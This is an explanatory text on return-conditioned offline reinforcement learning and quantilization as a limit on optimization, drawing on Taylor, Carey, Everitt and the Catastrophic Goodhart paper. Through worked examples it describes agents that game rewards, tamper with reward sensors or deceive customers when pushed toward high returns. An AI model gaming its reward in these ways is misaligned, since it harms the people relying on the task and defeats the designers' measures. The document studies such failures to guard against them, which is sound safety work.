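2. Add the same random amount to all its returns-to-go, so that the first is at least as high as the recorded maximum. For the robots, the new value can exceed that maximum by up to about 3,460 points.
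3. Train the network to predict the recorded action anyway.

The network thus learns to imitate the best 5% of episodes when a request is excessive. When Nguyen and colleagues applied this change to the top half of the episodes, or to all of them, results on the walking robot's replay data were poor, because excessive requests then led the network to imitate weak episodes too.

They tested each change separately on RvS, again requesting an expert's return:

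| Version of RvS | Running robot | Walking and hopping robots | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.1 | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| Trajectory weighting | 24.1 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| Conservative regularization | 56.2 | 81.5 | 73.1 |
| Both changes | 57.9 | 85.8 | 76.5 |
| Only the top 10% of episodes | 15.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 |
| Top 10% and conservative regularization | 51.7 | 81.9 | 71.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from preventing the collapse on the running robot, and the regularization alone achieves most of that. Weighting without regularization lowers the overall average. The best version scores only slightly above plain imitation of the top 10% (74.0 on average) and below conservative Q-learning (80.6).

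A network trained to imitate good episodes can sometimes earn higher returns than those episodes did. In the Atari games *Qbert* and *Seaquest*, Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the highest recorded return. The unchanged version of RvS did about as badly as random play, while the version with both changes earned much more than the recorded maximum. Its scores were still only 19.1 in *Qbert* and 1.4 in *Seaquest*, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

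### Making the network use the request

Other researchers have changed the network to give the request more influence. Yang and Zhang describe one such design, RADT, which adds an attention layer to each transformer block. In their tests, it reduced the matching error on the hopping robot's replay data to 6.5, from 11.4 for Decision Transformer. But on the running robot's replay data, its error was 50.2, compared with 29 for a policy that scored 50 whatever the request.

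Yang and Zhang's own network, Q-ALIGN DT, includes a small convolution layer that mixes each item in the sequence with the five before it. Removing the layer raised the average matching error on the three mediocre datasets from 9.2 to 14.2 but barely changed the best scores. The layer seems to help information about the request reach the rest of the network.

More attention to the request can't tell a network which actions a higher return needs when no recording shows them. Q-ALIGN DT gets this information from a critic, which ranks the policy's responses to different requests:

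1. Take a stretch of a recorded episode and let the policy predict an action at each step.
2. Add a random number, positive or negative, to every return-to-go in the stretch, and let the policy predict the actions again.
3. Compare the critic's estimates for the two actions at each step. The action for the higher request should have an estimate at least as high as the other's.
4. If the order is wrong, add the size of the difference to the loss. If it is right, add nothing.
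5. Keep training the policy to predict the recorded actions as well.

For the hopping robot, the random numbers have a standard deviation of 10,000 points, about three times an expert's return, so this training includes many requests far above the returns in the data.

The critic must improve along with the policy. If it learned only from the recorded actions, its estimates would reflect how the recorded players continued. Yang and Zhang therefore update the critic as if the policy's next action came from a higher request than the recorded one. When they stopped updating the critic after its initial training, the matching error on the mediocre datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came from low requests, where the robots often fell over early and earned almost nothing.

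On the running robot, Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3 with the mediocre data, compared with about 43 for plain imitation. With the replay data, it scored 57.1 and had a matching error of 17.8. A policy that matched every request up to 57.1 and then levelled off would have an error of about 16, so Q-ALIGN DT followed most of the requests within its reach.

The robot also runs faster when asked for a higher return. Yang and Zhang used this to make it run at chosen speeds, although the training rewards never specified a speed to match. The network needed calibration, so they tried 40 requests for the lowest speed and 40 for the highest, picked the best of each, and interpolated between them. The average return was −142, where 0 would mean matching the speed perfectly with no effort. Decision Transformer got −765 with the same calibration.

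### The limit of an ever larger request

Yang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, Q-ALIGN DT turns into a maximizer as the request grows without limit. In each state s it chooses the action with the highest value of Q(s, a), the critic's estimate. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a request R\* higher than any recorded return. No recorded action carries this label, so the imitation part of the loss places no constraint on the policy's action at R\*.
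2. Suppose that the policy reproduces each recorded action when given the return that followed it. Every recorded action a′ is then the policy's response to some request lower than R\*. The ranking part of the loss becomes the sum, over the recorded actions, of p(a′ | s) whenever Q(s, a′) is higher than the estimate for the policy's action at R\*. Here p(a′ | s) is how often the data contain a′ in state s.
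3. This sum is zero only if no recorded action has a higher estimate than the policy's action. If the data contain every possible action, the policy's action must therefore have the highest estimate of all.

Yang and Zhang consider this an advantage, because a very high request leads to actions with high estimated values instead of erratic behaviour. But it also removes much of the protection that imitation provides, because in the limit it no longer matters how rarely the recorded players took an action. Even if an action appears only once in a million choices, the sum is positive, so the policy must choose that action if the critic gives it the highest estimate.

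Real data don't satisfy the assumption that every action is recorded, which creates a second risk. The ranking loss doesn't penalize an unrecorded action whose estimate is higher than all the recorded ones, and critics often overestimate unrecorded actions. Decision Transformer avoids this problem because it has no critic, but a policy that maximizes a critic's estimate at high requests does not. If the highest estimate belongs to an action that games the reward, a larger request makes the policy more likely to take it.

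In practice the ranking loss has a weaker effect than the limit suggests, because it stops changing the policy once the actions are in the right order. Yang and Zhang also tried a version that kept widening the gap between correctly ordered actions. With the mediocre data, the hopping robot's score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 and the walking robot's from 95.1 to 14.3. They attribute the drops to the policy moving into regions where the critic is unreliable.

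They also added random noise to the critic's estimates during training, which reduced scores by only a few points. This is reassuring about small random errors, which tend to cancel over many training steps, but much less so about a consistent overestimate of one rare action, which always favours that action.

### Matching a request at each step

Doctor, a method introduced in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), limits the maximization by letting the critic choose only among actions that an imitator proposes. The paper calls a target feasible in a given situation if some action has a value equal or arbitrarily close to it, counting only actions whose values can be estimated reliably from the data. A target can therefore be infeasible even if it lies between the lowest and highest possible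 values. For example, if the only available actions are worth 2 and 8, no action matches a request for 5.

At each step, Doctor does the following:

1. It draws a number of requests from a narrow range around the user's target.
2. A transformer proposes one action for each request.
3. A critic that shares most of the same network estimates the value of each proposed action.
4. The program carries out the action whose estimate is closest to the target.
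5. It subtracts the reward from the target, adjusts for any discounting of later rewards, and repeats.

Pei and colleagues prove that the gap between the target and the true value of the chosen action is at most ρ + 2ε. Here ρ is the gap for the proposed action whose true value is closest to the target, and ε is the critic's largest error on the proposals. Suppose the target is 50, the proposals are worth 40, 47 and 60, and the critic is never wrong by more than 2. The smallest gap is 3, so the chosen action's value is within 7 of the target. More proposals can reduce ρ, but not ε. The bound applies to a single decision, and errors can still accumulate over an episode.

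If the target is higher than every estimate, the action whose estimate is closest to it is the one with the highest estimate. Doctor therefore also maximizes when the request is excessive, but only over the transformer's proposals, of which the tests used up to 300. If the transformer proposes an action once in a million draws, there is about a 0.03% chance that it will be among 300 proposals. This is a restriction compared with the limit of Q-ALIGN DT, but its strength depends on the transformer, which still has to extrapolate when requests exceed the data.

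Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return episodes from the replay data of the hopping and walking robots, then requested a wide range of returns. Doctor matched the requests more closely than Decision Transformer, including requests near and above the highest remaining return. In a separate test on the mediocre datasets, removing the critic's choice raised the average matching error from 12.0 to 28.6 on the walking robot, but only from 10.4 to 12.9 on the hopping robot.

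Requests can also be too low. In a small maze where the reward depends on the distance to a goal, Doctor earned 80.2 when asked for 80 and 46.9 when asked for 40, but 37.8 when asked for 10. Earning only 10 over the 300 steps would require staying about 3.4 units from the goal, which may not be possible in a maze that small.

### Choosing the request by trial

A simpler remedy is to replace any request above the recorded maximum with that maximum. Nguyen and colleagues found that the recorded maximum worked best for RvS on two of the walking robot's three datasets, but 80% of it worked best on the third. Capping requests also removes any chance of exceeding the returns in the data.

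Choosing a request is harder when the user asks for two things at once. Wachi and colleagues work with a version of Decision Transformer that takes both a desired reward and a desired safety cost, such as a penalty for driving too fast. Users usually request the highest recorded reward and the highest acceptable cost. Each number may be common in the data while the pair is absent, for example if every high-reward episode exceeded that cost limit. When they kept the reward request at the highest recorded level and varied the cost request, some policies exceeded the requested cost, some were far too cautious, and some did one or the other depending on the request.

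They prove that the gap between requested and achieved returns changes smoothly with the request, apart from small errors, and shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows. The proof requires a nearly deterministic environment and a pair of returns that the recorded players could have obtained, so it does not cover requests beyond their reach. Smoothness is still useful for choosing a request, because a trial of one request then gives information about similar ones. Their method, PLS, searches as follows:

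1. Start with a pair of requests already known to be safe, usually a low reward and a low cost.
2. Run the policy and record the reward and cost it achieves.
3. Fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts the results of other requests and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Accept a new request as safe only if a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the limit.
5. Try the most uncertain of the safe requests that could reveal further safe ones. Once little uncertainty remains, search among the safe requests for the one with the highest reward.

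PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all nine simulated tasks. The same type of policy with the usual requests broke the limit on two of them. In one of these, a four-legged robot moves in a circle, and the policy's cost was 2.23 times the limit. PLS reduced this to 0.77 times the limit, and the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where 1 is the reward of the best recorded episode. On a running task for the same kind of robot, PLS raised the reward from 0.72 to 0.78 and lowered the cost.

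The search needs live trials, which offline reinforcement learning was meant to avoid. But it needs far fewer than learning a policy from scratch, because it adjusts only two numbers. Its safety guarantee holds with high probability if the statistical model is accurate. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe runs may still occur.

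## Quantilization and the limits of its guarantee

A return counts only what its designers chose to measure, so behaviour that earns a high return may also do harm that the return doesn't count. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that trades shares for profit without regard to whether it causes a market crash. Asking such a program for unusually high profits could make crashes more common. A kind of agent called a quantilizer has a proven limit on how much more common crashes can become, and the same limit sometimes holds for a return-conditioned policy.

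### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper called *Quantilizers*. It needs three things. The base distribution, p₀, gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, for example how likely a person is to take it. The score, U(a), is an estimate of the expected utility of action a. The fraction q sets how selective the agent is. To choose an action, the quantilizer does the following:

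1. It ranks the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list until the base probabilities add up to q.
3. It draws one of the actions it has passed, giving each a probability of p₀(a)/q.

If the last action would take the total probability past q, the quantilizer counts only the part of that action's probability that fits. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

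The worker from an earlier example took a job paying 5 on 60% of days, one paying 8 on 30% and one paying 10 on 10%. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 takes the job paying 8 three quarters of the time and the job paying 10 otherwise, as does a policy asked for at least 8. With q = 0.2, it takes each of these two jobs half the time, because the best 20% of days are made up of the 10% that paid 10 and another 10% that paid 8. No threshold on pay produces that even split. Kolb therefore calls conditioning on a threshold a slightly restrictive version of quantilization in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp.

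Imitating the top 10% of episodes is quantilization over whole episodes with q = 0.1. In the 2021 robot tests, it did as well as using return labels.

### The bound and its proof

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that is not reflected in the score. The function c can be any nonnegative function, and nobody needs to know what it is. Let p_q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a.

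1. By construction, p_q(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a). Since c(a) is not negative, the inequality still holds.
3. Add up over all the actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected cost and the right side becomes 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

Suppose people doing a task cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then causes a disaster in at most one of every 100 attempts on average. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% by score. If disasters are equally common at all scores, the rate stays at one in 10,000. With q = 0.0001, the limit rises to one disaster per attempt, so it no longer guarantees anything.

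No other agent with this guarantee has a higher expected score. If a cost function is 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, an agent's expected cost is the probability that it takes that action. The guarantee therefore limits that probability to 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. The same limit applies to every action, so an agent maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

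Limiting a policy's KL divergence from its base distribution protects much less against rare actions than quantilization does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, and takes an action with a one-in-a-million base probability at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 38% of the time.

### Satisficers and maximizers

A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected utility is above some level, so it is allowed to always choose the action with the highest expected utility. It can also build a second machine that maximizes expected utility, which may be a very effective way to reach the required level.

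MIRI describes quantilization as a precise form of satisficing that can avoid this problem. If people facing some task would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one at most one time in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to perverse solutions. A maximizer told to reduce deaths from cancer might spread another fatal disease so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if it is rare enough in the base distribution.

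### From q to α

The proof uses only the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so it also works for requests that have nothing to do with a top fraction. Let E be any event that has probability α under the behaviour policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an episode τ given E is

p₀(τ | E) = p₀(τ) · P(E | τ) / α ≤ p₀(τ) / α,

because P(E | τ) cannot be more than 1. The expected cost among episodes where E happened is therefore at most 1/α times the expected cost among all episodes. The event could be a return of at least 8 or exactly 8, or a nine out of ten from a customer.

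If a requested return has coverage α, an unwanted side effect can thus be up to 1/α times as common among the episodes that achieved that return as among all recorded episodes. In the berry game, 3/8 of the recorded games returned 5, so this factor is at most 8/3. If only one episode in a thousand achieved the requested return, the factor can be as high as 1,000. Low coverage also loosens both of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' performance bounds, so it makes a request less reliable as well as less safe.

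Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests building a quantilizer from a language model by drawing many answers and keeping the best. A commenter on the post points out that this is trivial when the training data include rewards, because one can condition on a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far.

### Why the steps multiply out to 1/α

A return-conditioned policy draws one action at a time rather than drawing whole episodes from the records. The bound therefore applies only if these actions together produce the right distribution of episodes, which they do in a game without chance.

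Write v_t for the probability that the behaviour policy would earn the rest of the request from step t onwards. At each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of an action by P(g | s, a) / P(g | s). The denominator is v_t. Without chance, the action fixes the reward and the next state, so the numerator is v_(t+1). Over a whole episode of T steps that earns the request, the factors are

(v₂ / v₁) · (v₃ / v₂) · … · (1 / v_T) = 1 / v₁ = 1/α.

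Everything cancels except the first denominator, which is the coverage. For example, these are the factors for "gather, dig, dig" when the request is 5:

| Turn | Action | Chance of earning the request, before the action | Chance after it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gather | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | dig | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | dig | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The product is 8/3, which raises the probability of this episode from 1/8 to 1/3. The result assumes exact probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. If no recorded episode earned the requested return, α is zero and there is no bound.

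### Starting again after bad luck

Chance can break the bound badly. Imagine a salesperson who gets a phone call from a big customer on one morning in ten, which earns 10 points. In the afternoon, the salesperson either does paperwork, which earns nothing, or deceives a customer, which always earns 10. The recorded salespeople deceived someone on one afternoon in a thousand, whether or not the phone had rung. Their records for 10,000 days would look like this:

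| Morning | Afternoon | Days | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| call | paperwork | 999 | 10 |
| call | deceives a customer | 1 | 20 |
| no call | paperwork | 8,991 | 0 |
| no call | deceives a customer | 9 | 10 |

The return was 10 on 1,008 of these days, and 9 of those days involved deception. Sampling whole days from this group would produce deception 0.9% of the time. That is about nine times the usual rate, within the limit of 1/α, which is 9.9.

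A return-conditioned policy asked for 10 points deceives a customer on 90% of days, 900 times as often as the recorded salespeople. Most of the recorded successes came from the phone call, which the policy cannot cause. On a morning without a call, it still has to earn 10 points. The recorded salespeople did that only once in a thousand such mornings, always by deception, so reweighting again at that point makes deception 1,000 times as likely.

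Each chance event can cause a fresh start like this. If the remaining request has coverage of at least α in every state the policy reaches, the bound on the total factor grows to (1/α)^(k+1) after k chance events. Good luck has the opposite effect because it leaves less to earn, so ordinary behaviour is enough. Kolb therefore describes such a policy as risk-seeking in some situations and risk-avoiding in others.

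Taylor's quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because it ranks choices by expected utility, which already averages over luck. It could rank whole policies this way and draw one from the top fraction. Kolb thinks it is infeasible to break that draw down into separate choices of action.

Better labels can also restore the bound. A label that passes the test of Paster and colleagues gives no extra help in predicting the environment. Drawing actions one at a time from a policy that sees the full history then gives the same distribution of episodes as drawing whole episodes with that label, so the factor is again at most 1/α. In the sales example, the expected return is 1 for a day of paperwork and 11 for a day with deception. A policy asked for 1 would always do the paperwork, while a policy asked for 11 would deceive someone every day. Only one recorded day in a thousand is labeled 11, so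 the low coverage is a warning.

### Whole plans and single actions

It matters a great deal whether an agent quantilizes once for a whole plan or separately for each action. Suppose a clerk makes ten payments a day, each with a one-in-ten chance of being large, and that large payments score highest. Ten large payments on the same day would bankrupt the firm, but by chance this happens on only one day in 10^10.

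An agent that quantilizes each payment with q = 0.1 makes only large payments and bankrupts the firm on the first day. The factor of 10 applies to each of the day's ten payments, so the total factor is 10^10. An agent that quantilizes whole days with q = 0.1 bankrupts the firm at most once in 10^9 days on average. To keep the total factor down to 10 while choosing payments separately, the first agent would need q = 0.79 for each payment, which is close to plain imitation.

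So the objection that harmless steps may add up to an unusual plan is correct for an agent that quantilizes each action. If each payment did its own harm regardless of the others, the expected harm would rise by at most a factor of 10 in either case. But developers rarely know that harms are separate in this way, and in the most worrying plans the harm often depends on how the actions combine.

In a game without chance, a return-conditioned policy acts step by step but behaves like the agent that chooses whole days, because each step's factor depends on how much of the requested return is left. This protection lasts for one episode. If the episode is a day and the harm builds up over a year, the factors multiply again. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly. Retraining a policy on its own successes also multiplies the factors.

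### Leaving out the highest returns

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, which are the most likely to have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Conditioning a policy on a specific lower return excludes them. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded episodes, 10 exploited a bug and returned 100, 90 were honest successes that returned 80, and the rest returned less. A maximizer always exploits the bug, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so 10% of the time, and a policy conditioned on a return of exactly 80 never does.

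The request's guarantee is still slightly worse, because its coverage of 0.09 gives a factor of 11.1, compared with 10 for sampling from the top tenth. The bound allows for harm in any episode, including those that returned 80. Under that assumption, leaving out the top episodes lowers the score without improving the guarantee. For example, sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles has the same factor as sampling from the top tenth but a lower average score.

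Cutting off the top makes sense if there is reason to think that errors are concentrated there. Someone who knew exactly how errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that point, with no need to choose randomly. But small mistakes about the distribution can change the calculated percentile a lot. Requesting an exact return also gives no protection against a bug that happens to produce that return.

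### Choosing q

If developers know how often the base distribution causes disasters, they can divide that rate by the highest rate they will accept to find the minimum q. With a base rate of one in 10,000 and a tolerance of one in 1,000, q should be at least 0.1. Usually they don't know the base rate, but they may be able to measure how accurate the score is on ordinary actions.

Let V(a) be the true value of an action, and suppose that the average gap between U(a) and V(a) is at most k under the base distribution. Developers can estimate k by comparing scores with careful human judgements of ordinary actions that played no part in building the score. Such a limit on the error for new cases of the same kind is called a *generalization bound*. The gap is never negative, so it can play the part of the cost in the proof. The average gap under the quantilizer is then at most k/q, which gives

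average true value ≥ average score − k/q.

A smaller q raises the average score but also the possible error, so an intermediate q gives the best guarantee. For example, if scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. Subtracting the largest possible error, k/q, gives a guaranteed value of 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q = √(2k).

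| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed value of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The more reliable the score, the more strongly the agent can safely optimize for it. A fuller version of the method replaces the single score with a probability distribution over utility functions, then picks the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the measured accuracy. This policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes excludes the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too uncertain.

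One reply to the argument is that almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best one under some assumption about the errors, so the proof favours quantilizing only if the average error on ordinary actions is what developers actually know. Another is that quantilizing limits overestimates but doesn't remove them, and developers will always be tempted to lower q a little further, because each small reduction improves the score and adds only a little risk. A third is that developers can infer little about long plans from an error measured on single actions, for the same reason that they could infer little about the firm from a bound on each payment.

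### Hidden benefits

Taylor's bound assumes that the score never underestimates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when it does. Carey writes the true performance of an action as U(a) + I(a), where I(a) is an implicit reward that the designer never wrote down. The only thing known about it is that it averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. There are four cases:

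- If I is never positive, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average score minus k/q. This is Taylor's result.
- If I can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further c · (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1, that is 9c.
- If I has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain imitation or maximizing gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing is never better than both.
- If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

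Hidden benefits can conceal hidden harms. Suppose half of the ordinary actions do 100 points of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 points of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look fine. But the top tenth by score might consist entirely of harmful actions, and a quantilizer would then do 100 points of harm every time. MIRI notes the same weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

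Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | What the reward measures | What the designer wants | Recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mountain Car* | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| *Hopper* | leaning forward | stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| *Video Pinball* | game score | a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

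The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the top fraction q of episodes, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents gamed all three rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task.

The quantilizers did not do as well against plain imitation. In *Hopper*, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. *Video Pinball* was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, because its hidden reward is never positive. Carey points out that a network has only a sample from the base distribution and copies the top fraction imperfectly. The sample was small, since the top 1% of 380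 pinball episodes is about four.

### Faulty reward signals

Even when the reward is well designed, the agent may receive the wrong signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum. They prove that no agent can handle such faults in general. For any set of true rewards, there is another world in which the good and bad states are swapped but the faulty signal is the same. An agent behaves identically in both worlds, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

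Everitt and colleagues show that a maximizer can still settle in one of the worst states even when faults are rare and good states are plentiful. The same is true of an agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward, because it cannot learn which states are faulty.

Choosing at random among the high-reward places helps here. Suppose a robot can stand in 100 places. The shower shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, another 20 places show 0.9 and are worth 0.9, and the remaining 79 are worth 0.5. A maximizer stands in the shower and gets a true reward of 0. A robot that picks at random from the 21 places showing at least 0.9 chooses the shower about 5% of the time, and its true reward averages 0.86. If 20 of those 21 places were faulty, the same robot would nearly always choose a faulty one. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that quantilization may be more robust when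 high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### A safe base distribution

The bound compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it offers little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. A uniform distribution over all possible actions is easy to define, but there is no particular reason to think it is safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizing from a uniform distribution as one of several decision rules. If most possible outcomes require controlling a lot of resources, then for most goals, most of the outcomes ranked in the top tenth by that goal will require it too.

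Human behaviour is the usual alternative. Jermyn considers training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe what a good person would do to accomplish some task. The model might instead describe the plan of someone who only believes they are good. A quantilizer with a small q is also more likely to choose answers that are rare under the model, where the model may be imitating something other than a person, such as a deceptive AI. Quantilizing can make the model's mistakes, as well as human ones, up to 1/q times as likely. If people never take some harmful action but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it once in 100 tries.

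Rare harms are also hard to rule out by checking the records. After 10,000 episodes without a disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer that can raise the base rate by up to a factor of 100 could therefore have a disaster rate of 3%. The bound has the advantage that nobody has to write down the cost function, but someone still has to estimate the average cost under the base distribution.

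A commenter on Jermyn's post accepts that quantilizing does not make a language model safer, but argues that it is meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. This seems right, but it limits the method to tasks that people already do fairly well.

### The cost in performance

Limiting an agent to behaviour that people sometimes produce also limits what it can achieve. If people solve a problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows a billionfold increase in harm. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

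Quantilization also takes a lot of computation. Sampling from the top 1% takes about 100 draws per answer and narrows the choice by a factor of only 100, or 6.6 bits. Jermyn expects that using the same computing power to train a larger model for longer would usually do more. One suggested remedy is to train a second model on the filtered answers. A return-conditioned policy also needs only one draw per action when it runs, provided its training data contain enough successes.

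### Quantilization as inference

There is no established way to build a quantilizer for long tasks. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum about AI and rationality, calls it "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

Kolb proposes to adapt existing algorithms that treat reinforcement learning as inference. These algorithms usually weight each episode by the exponential of its return, which is the tilt discussed earlier. Kolb would replace that weight with a smooth step,

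weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − m)/w)),

where R is the return, m is the threshold and w is the width of the step. The weight is close to 0 well below the threshold, 1/2 at the threshold and close to 1 well above it. As w shrinks to zero, the step becomes a sharp threshold and the agent becomes a quantilizer. If m is far above every return, the weights become proportional to exp(R/w), which is the tilt again. An algorithm could start with a wide step, which is easier to learn from, and narrow it during training.

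In practice, this means giving the algorithm the logarithm of the weight instead of the return. With w = 1, raising the return from 5 points below the threshold to the threshold adds 4.3 to the logarithm. The next 5 points add 0.7, and all further increases add less than 0.01 in total. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by pushing the return far past the threshold. The logarithm depends on the total return, not on each reward separately, so the algorithm must also track the rewards so far.

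The proof of the bound extends to any such weighting, and the factor is the largest weight divided by the average weight. For the worker with three jobs, a threshold of 8 and a width of 1 give an average weight of 0.27, so no job becomes more than 3.75 times as common. The worker would take the one-in-a-million job paying 100 on only about one day in 270,000, whereas under the tilt with κ = 0.75 the worker took it practically every day.

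The smooth step has the same problem with chance as an ordinary request. Kolb plans to modify soft Q-learning, which already includes a correction that stops the tilt from favoring risk, but expects the new weights to need further changes. The proposed tests would use simple games with deliberately flawed rewards and small language models trained on imperfect reward models. The language model tests would use the standard KL penalty as a baseline.

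## High scores obtained by gaming the measure

When a user requests a very high return, the policy imitates the episodes that earned it, regardless of how. Some of these episodes may involve *specification gaming*, scoring high on the stated reward in a way the reward's designers did not want. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it collects could empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again. A high return can come from skill, luck or gaming. As the return rises, gaming can become by far the most likely explanation, even if it is very rare in the full dataset.

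### One gamed episode in a thousand

Suppose that the robot cleaned honestly in 99.9% of its recorded episodes. The returns of these episodes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In the other 0.1% the robot collected its own dust, and the returns have a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 20. An honest episode is worth its return to the owner, and a gamed one is worth nothing. If chance plays no part, a perfectly trained policy games the reward as often as the matching recorded episodes did:

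| Requested return | Gamed, for exactly this return | Gamed, for at least this return | Average worth, for exactly this return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.2% | 4% | 130 |
| 140 | 1.6% | 18% | 138 |
| 150 | 15% | 62% | 128 |
| 160 | 69% | 94% | 49 |
| 170 | 97% | 99.5% | 5 |

As the return rises from 130 to 170, honest episodes become about 7,000 times rarer and gamed ones almost three times as common, so the odds of gaming rise by a factor of about 20,000. The owner gets the cleanest floor by requesting a return of about 143. With higher requests, the return keeps rising as requested, but the floor gets dirtier.

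Asking for the top 5% of episodes is much safer. Those episodes have returns above about 125, and about 2% of them are gamed, which is close to the quantilizer bound of 2% here.

Making gaming rarer helps less than one might expect. When one episode in a thousand is gamed, honest and gamed episodes are equally common at a return of about 157. When one in 100,000 is gamed, that return rises only to about 174.

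Random checks of the data can miss rare gaming, just as they can miss rare disasters, but gamed episodes are easier to find because they are concentrated among the highest returns. Out of 100,000 records, about 100 are gamed, and about 67 of those would be among the 100 records with the highest returns. Anyone who plans to request a high return should therefore read the episodes that achieved it.

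### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

In the robot example, gamed returns are more spread out than honest ones, so an extremely high return is more likely to be gamed than honest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens in general as the requested score rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

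Suppose the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and a request sets a threshold, U ≥ t. Whether a high score indicates a high true value then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The sizes of financial losses are often heavy-tailed, while normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

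Their theorem for heavy-tailed error has four assumptions:

- V and X are independent, so knowing how good something is tells you nothing about the error in its score.
- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors have a very large sum, this is almost always because one of them is very large.
- Large true values are rarer than large errors by more than a linear factor. In symbols, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p > 1.

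Under these assumptions, the average of V given U ≥ t approaches the overall average of V as t grows, so an extreme request gets no more true value on average than no request.

With light-tailed error, by contrast, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. V and X must again be independent and V must have a finite average, but V must also have no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must approach zero as t grows.

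A small example shows the heavy-tailed case. Let V be the number of heads someone tosses before the first tail, which averages 1. Let the error be a whole number that is at least x with probability 1/(x + 1)². The average true value among the cases that reach each threshold is:

| Score of at least | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 |
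| 100 | 1.04 |

Selection helps at first, because moderately high scores often come from a real run of heads. But a run of 20 heads happens about once in a million tries, while an error of 20 or more happens once in 441. So nearly all scores above 20 come from large errors added to ordinary coin tosses. If the error could never exceed 3, a score of 20 would guarantee at least 17 heads.

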